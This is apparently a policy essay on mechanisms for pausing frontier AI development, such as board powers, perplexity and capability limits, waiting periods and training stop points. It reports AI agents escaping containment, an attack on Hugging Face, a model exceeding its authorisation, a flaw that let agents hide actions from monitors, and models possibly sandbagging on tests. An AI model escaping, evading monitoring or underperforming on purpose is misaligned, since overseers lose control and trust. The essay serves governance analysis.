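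A slowdown is easy to start when one person controls the company. After saying "Dario is right," Musk could have ordered one the same afternoon without asking any trustees. But he could also have reversed it the next day, so rivals would have less reason to rely on a promise from SpaceX than on one from a company whose board had to approve any change.

### What directors may give up for safety

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act with care and in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will generally not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on good information and without a personal interest in it. A board could easily defend a six-week pause after a security failure as protecting the company from lawsuits and lost customers.

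A slowdown of several years, mainly for the good of people outside the company, would be harder to defend. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled that the directors of the advertising site Craigslist could not protect its community culture for its own sake without regard to shareholders' losses. But Delaware directors can also be sued for ignoring danger. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the board of an ice-cream maker that had no system for monitoring food safety, after contaminated products killed three people. An AI company's directors would be wise to have a system for hearing about serious incidents.

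Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose boards must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Their directors can therefore accept a loss for safety's sake without claiming that it will pay off later, but they do not have to. People outside the company cannot sue them for racing, and the law protects a reasonable choice either way. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter, because it requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters.

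Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it sold shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50. OpenAI has not listed, so it has no public prospectus to compare. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Altman called going public this year "ill-advised" and that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027.

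The listing makes it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic if they think it has struck the wrong balance as a public benefit corporation. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2 percent of its shares to bring such a suit, a stake worth about $22 billion in Anthropic at the offer price. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. An investor who wanted faster development could now sue as easily as one who wanted more caution, though neither would find it easy to win.

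Anthropic's public shareholders still cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Investor pressure is more likely to come through the share price, which affects what staff earn and how cheaply the company can raise money. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the amount due in that first year, and raised another $107 billion around the listing. It could pay for a short slowdown, but probably not one that stopped its growth for years.

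### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. As an example, it said it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also told them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities, even if this lowered its share price. Such warnings should help the board if it later orders a slowdown, since shareholders bought their shares knowing that this might happen.

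The same document contains a strong commercial case against slowing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months while its rivals continued, it would have no models in the age group that earns most of its money. It would lose much less if every company stopped releasing models at the same time, because customers would have no newer model to switch to.

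Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for pacing. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic said his call concerned models able to automate AI research completely, which it expected companies to be able to train soon. The release is consistent with that explanation, but the explanation also lets Anthropic put off the hard decision about slowing down until such a model is close. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects new models might by then arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

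Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. The six-week delay in November, a month later, partly contradicts that reading, though it was much shorter than the year or two of extra research that Amodei had hoped for.

### The five days at OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal freedom than almost any other company board, because it belonged to a non-profit and its directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying in a short statement that he had not been consistently candid with them. Five days later he was back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capital firms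 and OpenAI's staff had pressed for his return.

The staff probably had the most influence. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at over $80 billion. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI company without its researchers. They had also given the staff little explanation for the decision.

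The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive for the company's new board. It found that the previous directors had acted within their authority, and that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. The dismissal is a good test of whether a board can overrule staff and investors, but a less direct test of whether it could order a pause. Staff might accept six weeks without new training runs more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive, but they might resist just as hard if a long pause threatened the value of their shares.

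After Altman's return, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Her argument seems stronger. Anthropic's directors answer to shareholders and have clearer duties than OpenAI's had, but nothing in its share structure stops researchers from leaving for a rival that is still training. An agreement between companies could help, because unhappy staff would have fewer places to go if all of them had slowed down.

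A board that might have to overrule its chief executive can prepare by choosing a temporary replacement and explaining to staff what would trigger a halt and why. OpenAI's directors had to do both in a few days, under pressure from people who wanted their decision reversed.

### The argument of "Who Can Say No?"

In "Who Can Say No?", published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI one delegated decision at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while that can still change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to do so. Control therefore requires both the ability to switch a system off and someone with the information, independence and time to decide to do it.

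They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what can they do if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to check?

Rosenbacke and colleagues would count an answer only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that others can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never tested a stop may say so instead. The group would publish anything vaguer as a non-answer.

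The paper proposes one measure for each question. The decision record described earlier would show who decided. An outside supervisor, based at the company and paid from a common fund, could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. The company would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If the checks on one generation are unfinished when work on the next begins, the company is building up what the paper calls "review debt".

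The supervisor would need a contract with the company and eventually a law, so Rosenbacke and colleagues ask the first company only to publish information, which it can do alone. It would publish a governance map showing who holds each power to stop work, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. It would also publish summaries of its decision records, the two durations, and a rule on which checks it must finish before the next step. None of this would reveal what its models can do or commit it to slowing down, so its rivals would gain little.

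Anthropic's November delay is a good partial answer to the question of who can say no. It has a named person, a date, a minimum length and a stop that somebody used. A governance map would also show who could have ordered the delay if Amodei had refused. Probably the best reason to ask companies for this is that they would be embarrassed to answer "nobody."

The evidence that publication leads to stronger measures is less convincing. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and find that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But they chose the list themselves, and most of the mechanisms on it lasted, so it can't show how many single rules failed to develop further. They accept that these comparisons are "principles, not proof". Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools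 for the kind of decision review they recommend.

The commercial argument is that hospitals, banks and ministries can adopt AI faster if they can show who checked it, so the first company to give them that information should sell more. Its proponents admit that this works only if buyers ask for it. For now, Anthropic's own account of its revenue suggests that buyers care more about having the newest model.

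A governance map of OpenAI in November 2023 could have accurately shown a board with full power to dismiss the chief executive, yet badly misled readers about whether a dismissal would last. A useful map would also name those who could make a decision fail, such as a cloud supplier, a large investor or staff who can all leave together. Requiring a tested stop helps with this, especially if the test includes how staff and suppliers would respond.

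### Protecting staff who raise the alarm

These powers are of little use if the person who sees the problem keeps quiet. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their model on Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line and nobody may punish them for it. An AI researcher who did the same could delay a release that thousands of colleagues, most of them shareholders, were counting on.

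California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who merely noticed strange traffic, as OpenAI's did in May, might not qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass what it receives to their directors at least every quarter. A quarterly report would reach the board long after an attack like July's was over, so companies would need a faster route for urgent warnings.

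Companies can also use contracts to silence people. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic also hid such terms in severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to use these clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

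At least one senior researcher has been able to speak freely. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, publicly put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job, but few employees are as prominent, and he was not trying to stop a particular training run. Junior staff would depend more on confidentiality, which is hard to keep when only a handful of people could have seen the problem.

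## Choosing a measure of progress and setting a limit on it

People with the authority to halt a training run also need to know when to halt it. For several companies to stop at the same point, they need a common measure of their progress. OpenAI proposed one on 22 November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different kind of limit, on how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one.

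A usable measure has to meet four requirements, and no measure proposed so far meets them all. It should mean roughly the same thing at every company, since otherwise each can claim to be further from the limit than its rivals. It should be hard to game. Companies now want their models to score well on public tests, but a limit would give them a reason to make a strong model look weak, which is often easier. The measure should also give warning before a dangerous capability appears, or at least before staff start using a model that has it. Finally, a company should be able to disclose the number without teaching its rivals how to build the model.

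### What log-perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To find out how well it predicts, researchers take text that it did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token),

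where the sum runs over all N tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Lower is better for both, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.80, which makes the perplexity about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

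Pretraining works by lowering this number, so every developer already tracks some version of it. OpenAI published the values for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own internal code. The table gives the values in Pachocki's post. The perplexities and probabilities are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) | What OpenAI saw |
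|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | One "groundbreaking" result after another |
| Expected next window | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki's case for using log-perplexity as the measure depends on his view that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, mostly bring them out. If so, a limit on log-perplexity would act on the source of new capabilities, including those nobody has thought to test for. It would also work regardless of how much of the research AI was doing. He adds that tests become obsolete, and that the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little left to measure by GPT-4.

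### The limit OpenAI proposed

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.70 to 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and writes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well in that range, as models become better at noticing when they are being tested or trained.

He asks frontier developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such a model, on rules for evaluating it and for attacking its safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. He also asks them to set a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the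 reasoning a model writes out as it works. Further limits would follow the first.

Pachocki did not say that the first limit should be 0.70. He also did not say what the new kind of monitor would have to catch or who would decide whether it worked. Companies may find these two questions harder to settle than the number. They could, for example, require a monitor to detect a fixed share of deliberately planted sabotage without raising too many false alarms. Without an agreed test, a company close to the limit could announce that its latest monitor qualified.

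A company can calculate log-perplexity at any point in a pretraining run, so it could stop before crossing a limit and before anyone had given the model tools or put it to work. But nobody can predict the consequences of reaching a given value. Pachocki concedes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made the same point more bluntly in a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." This unpredictability is a good reason to have a limit, but it gives little help in choosing between 0.72 and 0.68.

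### The weaknesses of perplexity

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test data, different mixtures of training text and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.80, while another's cuts it into 200 longer tokens and its model scores 1.00. Multiplying the score by the number of tokens gives 200 for both, or 0.2 per character, so the two models predict the passage equally well even though one appears to be far ahead.

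Companies can solve the tokenizer problem by reporting error per character. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model that had seen more code like OpenAI's would do better on OpenAI's sample without being more capable in general. Rivals would probably need a new set of test texts, of several kinds, that an outside body kept secret. Mowshowitz would start with an easier step, having each company publish how its own models progress over time, even if nobody could yet compare companies. A limit could then restrict how much each company improved on its own past models, but this would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the agreement began.

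A more serious weakness is that the measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR estimates that, over the same period, the programming tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew from those that take a human programmer 4 minutes to those that take about 6 hours. A limit on perplexity would have almost entirely missed this 90-fold increase.

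A company near a limit of 0.70 could therefore stop pretraining at 0.71 and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning. It could also leave most code out of pretraining, which would raise the model's score on a code sample, and then teach the model to program in a later stage under another name. Pachocki himself notes that algorithmic progress can blur the boundary between stages. An agreement would have to specify exactly when in training a company takes the measurement and include a second measure for later training.

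Pachocki's last two concessions are about what a given value means. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, so a company that limits it cannot know which danger it is avoiding. Its floor is also unknown. Some choices in code, such as variable names, are arbitrary, and no model could predict them all. If the floor for OpenAI's sample were 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the error that models can still remove. If the floor were 0.30, the same drop would remove only 13 percent. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so limits at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

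OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and connected it to the White House Accord's promise of common standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped that other companies would follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from any other company. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named one to use instead.

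### How soon OpenAI could reach the next window

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the published log-perplexity of OpenAI's models against their release dates. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

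The new rate leaves much less time to negotiate a limit. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but 4.6 months at the new rate of 0.156 a year. If companies needed six months to agree on a limit of 0.70, OpenAI could already have passed it.

This is a straight-line illustration, not a forecast, and OpenAI may already be below 0.76. Its chart includes an unreleased internal model that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out of their fit. Mowshowitz describes this model as a further step beyond GPT-6.2. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) guesses that the mathematics results came from GPT-6.2 or from an internal model built on the same pretraining. If that is right, 0.76 is probably GPT-6.2's value and the newest model scores lower. At the new rate, every 0.01 below 0.76 shortens the wait by about 23 days, so a model at 0.73 would be 2.3 months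 from 0.70. The chart also uses release dates, and a company has its models before it releases them.

The two slopes come from at most 13 models from one company. The early slope averages a quick fall from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a long stretch of little change. Part of that flat stretch may come from the measurement. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI's test sample is small.

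If the acceleration is real, how long it lasts depends on its cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. gw thinks the default explanation should be that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the results of two years' ordinary research at once in a model code-named Spud, at about the time the line bends. Such catching up can happen only once, so the steep slope would flatten before long.

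Pachocki thinks the opposite could happen. He compares pretraining research with mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from little success to a stream of results, and thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge as soon as 2027. The new rate would then be too slow. gw's account fits the timing of the bend well, but it explains past progress and does not rule out the surge Pachocki fears. A limit with a wide margin would be safer than one that relied on either prediction.

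### What companies could limit instead

**Training compute** is the number of calculations used to train a model. For pretraining, it is roughly six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) multiplied by the number of training tokens. Its advantages for setting a limit are that a company can work it out before a run begins, the unit is the same everywhere, and the total reveals little about how the model works.

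But measuring compute misses improvements in how efficiently a company uses it. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a company could stay under a fixed cap and, after three years, train a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. It could also let the finished model reason for longer on each problem, which uses compute that a cap on training does not count. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. AI that does research could make the problem worse by finding more efficient algorithms.

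**Task time horizons** measure more directly what models can do. METR gives models programming tasks, records how long each would take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The unit is easy to understand, and outsiders can test any company's model in the same way. But the estimates become very uncertain when a model can do nearly all the tasks. In April, Lee reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to tell whether the model would have passed a 24-hour limit.

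The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that models at OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks in the companies' daily work than the benchmark suggests. It also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, limits based on METR's figures might take effect earlier than the danger requires. That may be a tolerable error in a safety rule, but companies would use it to argue for a higher limit.

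A company could keep its measured horizon down by training less on the kinds of task in METR's test and more on everything else. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of the tasks and that only 14 fall in an important range of lengths. The risk it describes is that companies will inflate their scores, but the same descriptions would help a company that wanted a low score. Progress is already uneven in this way without intent to deceive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration in four measures and found none in WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

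**Dangerous-capability tests** are the easiest measure to justify to the public because they directly measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Amodei prefers them to caps on computing power. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that his September essay suggested checkpoints, at which a model that reached a set capability would have to show specific safety properties before its developer could go further. His second essay proposes that a qualified government agency choose the thresholds. It gives no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

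Such tests can find only the dangers their designers thought of, and usually only after a company has trained the model. The results also depend on the tester's effort. A company could stay under a limit by giving its model few tools and little time, or by testing a version that it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that recognized a capability test could deliberately do badly on it. In a November note published by METR, three researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, though this does not show that any model has deliberately done badly. Publishing detailed results might also help attackers choose a model.

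**The share of AI research done by AI** measures the process that worries people most. Anthropic's scaling policy already has a similar threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Shortly before its listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report on Anthropic's pace that the company had probably already crossed it. The company and an informed outsider reached different conclusions from the same definition, so a limit worded this way would start with an argument over whether anyone had reached it.

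Much of the difficulty is in working out why progress sped up. Critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread, offers another explanation. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough then. Both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic started later. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how easily a company could argue that its progress did not count towards the limit.

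METR (2026) adds that faster progress becomes visible only after a model already has the new capabilities. In July it proposed an earlier signal, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two made the training 1 to 1.5 percent faster. Stronger models have come out since, and one contest is weak evidence about the much larger experiments inside a frontier developer.

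A company could keep AI's official share of research low by having a person approve each step and recording the work as human. Even an accurate share could mislead, because it wouldn't show how much the AI's work mattered. Pachocki argues that the general debate about automating researchers overlooks how much could change if AI contributed to one area, pretraining algorithms. An AI that did 5 percent of a company's research could matter more than one that did half of it, if the 5 percent included a much better way to pretrain models.

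Perplexity and dangerous-capability tests seem the most useful pair, since perplexity gives an early warning of general progress and the tests detect gains from later training. A rule that took effect when either value passed its limit would block the simplest way to evade each measure. The rule would still depend on the company measuring both honestly.

### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which people no longer take part. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait for a fixed period before using it to develop the next one. An inspector would need to check only a date and who was using the model for what, and would not have to measure AI's share of research.

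Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. The table compares the terms of the commitment with those of the legal proposal. The commitment's wording is from the essay, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and the proposal's terms are from Diario TI's account.

| | Proposed for law | Adopted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
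| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days after training |
| Models covered | Much more capable ones | Each one that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Developing the next frontier models | Research aimed at improving future models' capabilities |
| Safety research | Allowed | Allowed, since the ban covers only capabilities research |
| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency | Anthropic |
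| Status | Binding on frontier developers | An experiment |

Anthropic may lengthen its delay over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

A wait sets a company back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a company that waits W days loses W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress. If the new model made research 30 percent faster, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lose about 3 days of progress and the legal proposal's wait would lose 14 to 21. If it doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore does little at today's more modest gains and slows a company most when each model speeds up research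 a great deal, which is when the risk of runaway self-improvement is greatest.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants development to stop, was nearly speechless at the offer of a 14-day wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would add that much only if the previous model contributed nothing in the meantime. The AI Futures Project suggests a much stricter rule, that companies do research only with models about nine months old. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, rejected the whole approach as too weak, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts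 and Lawmakers Warn*.

*Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, raises the opposite objection. The essay supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development, but warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as a danger. Researchers have long used AI this way, and the essay argues that restrictions could slow US economic growth and weaken the country against foreign competitors. A waiting period does restrict ordinary assistance as well as full automation, since for those 14 days a researcher could not ask the new model to fix an error in capabilities code. That seems a small burden for two weeks, but it would be harder to justify for 90 days if the new model had turned out to be only a little better than the old one.

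Anthropic's wording also leaves some ways to keep to the commitment without slowing down. The 14 days begin after training, so researchers are not clearly barred from using an unfinished version of the model during training. A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones and say that none of them advanced the frontier. It could also class work on training methods as safety research, since better ways of scoring a model's behaviour can make it both safer and more capable. And if a company would have spent two weeks testing a model before its researchers used it anyway, the wait would not slow it down. For Anthropic, the main benefit is probably practice in keeping a finished model away from its own researchers, which it would have to do for much longer under the law Amodei proposes.

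## Adding stopping points to training and release

A limit on perplexity or dangerous capabilities slows development only if developers stop work when they reach it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically test models before deployment, during training and after deployment, and that their policies already set conditions for halting if safeguards are inadequate. This testing schedule does not clearly cover the decision to begin a large training run or the first internal use of a new model.

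A fuller set of stopping points might have six stages.

| Stage | Evidence to ask for | What a halt stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | A capability forecast, a secure cluster and a safety case | The new run | Smaller experiments, work with existing models |
| Continuing the run | Tests on saved copies of the model | The rest of the run | Study of the saved copies |
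| Reinforcement learning with tools | Escape tests, checks on the scoring, working monitors | Training in which agents act | Pretraining, training without tools |
| Internal deployment | Tests for sabotage and unauthorised actions | Staff use of the model | Safety tests, use of older models |
| Limited release | Tests of the safeguards against misuse | Access for chosen customers | Internal use and all training |
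| General release | Results from the limited release | Public access | Everything else |

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work at several of these stages in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), named for the company's most capable line of models, describes that summer's halts. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause, and Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the model OpenAI withheld.

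| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI, large reinforcement learning run | The same attack | Training of a future version of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security rules for the training environment |
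| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Escape tests, repairs and no internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authorisation | The release | For good | None, since GPT-6.2 replaced it |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security by January |

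Anthropic made two narrower halts in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In an essay summarised in Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's models had caused incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe.

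### Starting a large run

Stopping is easiest before a training run begins, because the company has spent little on the run and has no new model to contain. But this is also when the company knows least about the model, since it can't test it yet.

In September OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that a frontier training run should be preceded by a safety case, a kind of document long used in safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the term to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning it. Before release, a company argues that a finished model is safe for the people who will use it, but before training it has to argue that making the model is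 safe, however the model turns out.

For a run in which agents use tools, the main claim might be that they will do no serious harm outside the company. The company could support it with three arguments:

- The agents cannot leave their environment. Evidence for this would come from people, or other agents, trying to break out.
- If an agent did get out, staff would notice and stop it in time. The company could plant misbehaviour and record how long staff took to catch it.
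- The scoring gives agents no reason to try. Someone would have to inspect the tasks, especially those that no model has solved.

A company can easily make such a case look stronger than it is. Suppose one agent in 100 would find a way out, and monitoring would miss one escape in ten. Multiplying the two gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that a given agent escapes unnoticed. About 1,200 agents took part in the events of July, and with that many the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent. The multiplication also assumes that containment and monitoring fail independently, which they may not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Monitoring would have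 missed far more than one in ten escapes by agents using that flaw.

Somebody also has to decide whether the safety case is good enough, and the company that wrote it has a reason to say yes because it wants to start training. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He does not see how anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company could not game, and points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's law alongside its own scaling policy. Safety cases have the same weakness. A company could reduce it by giving the draft to people whose job is to find flaws, and by deciding beforehand which findings would stop the run.

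OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the first demonstration focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Companies would not have to write a full case for every run, but they would have to predict which runs will cross a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such predictions have not gone well.

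Anthropic's November delay is so far the clearest example of a halt at this stage. Mathur reports that Amodei had raised the standards that the company must meet before it trains its next generation of models, and describes several measures besides the delay itself:

- Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar ones.
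- It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write.
- It is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data so that models come out better aligned.
- It assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training.

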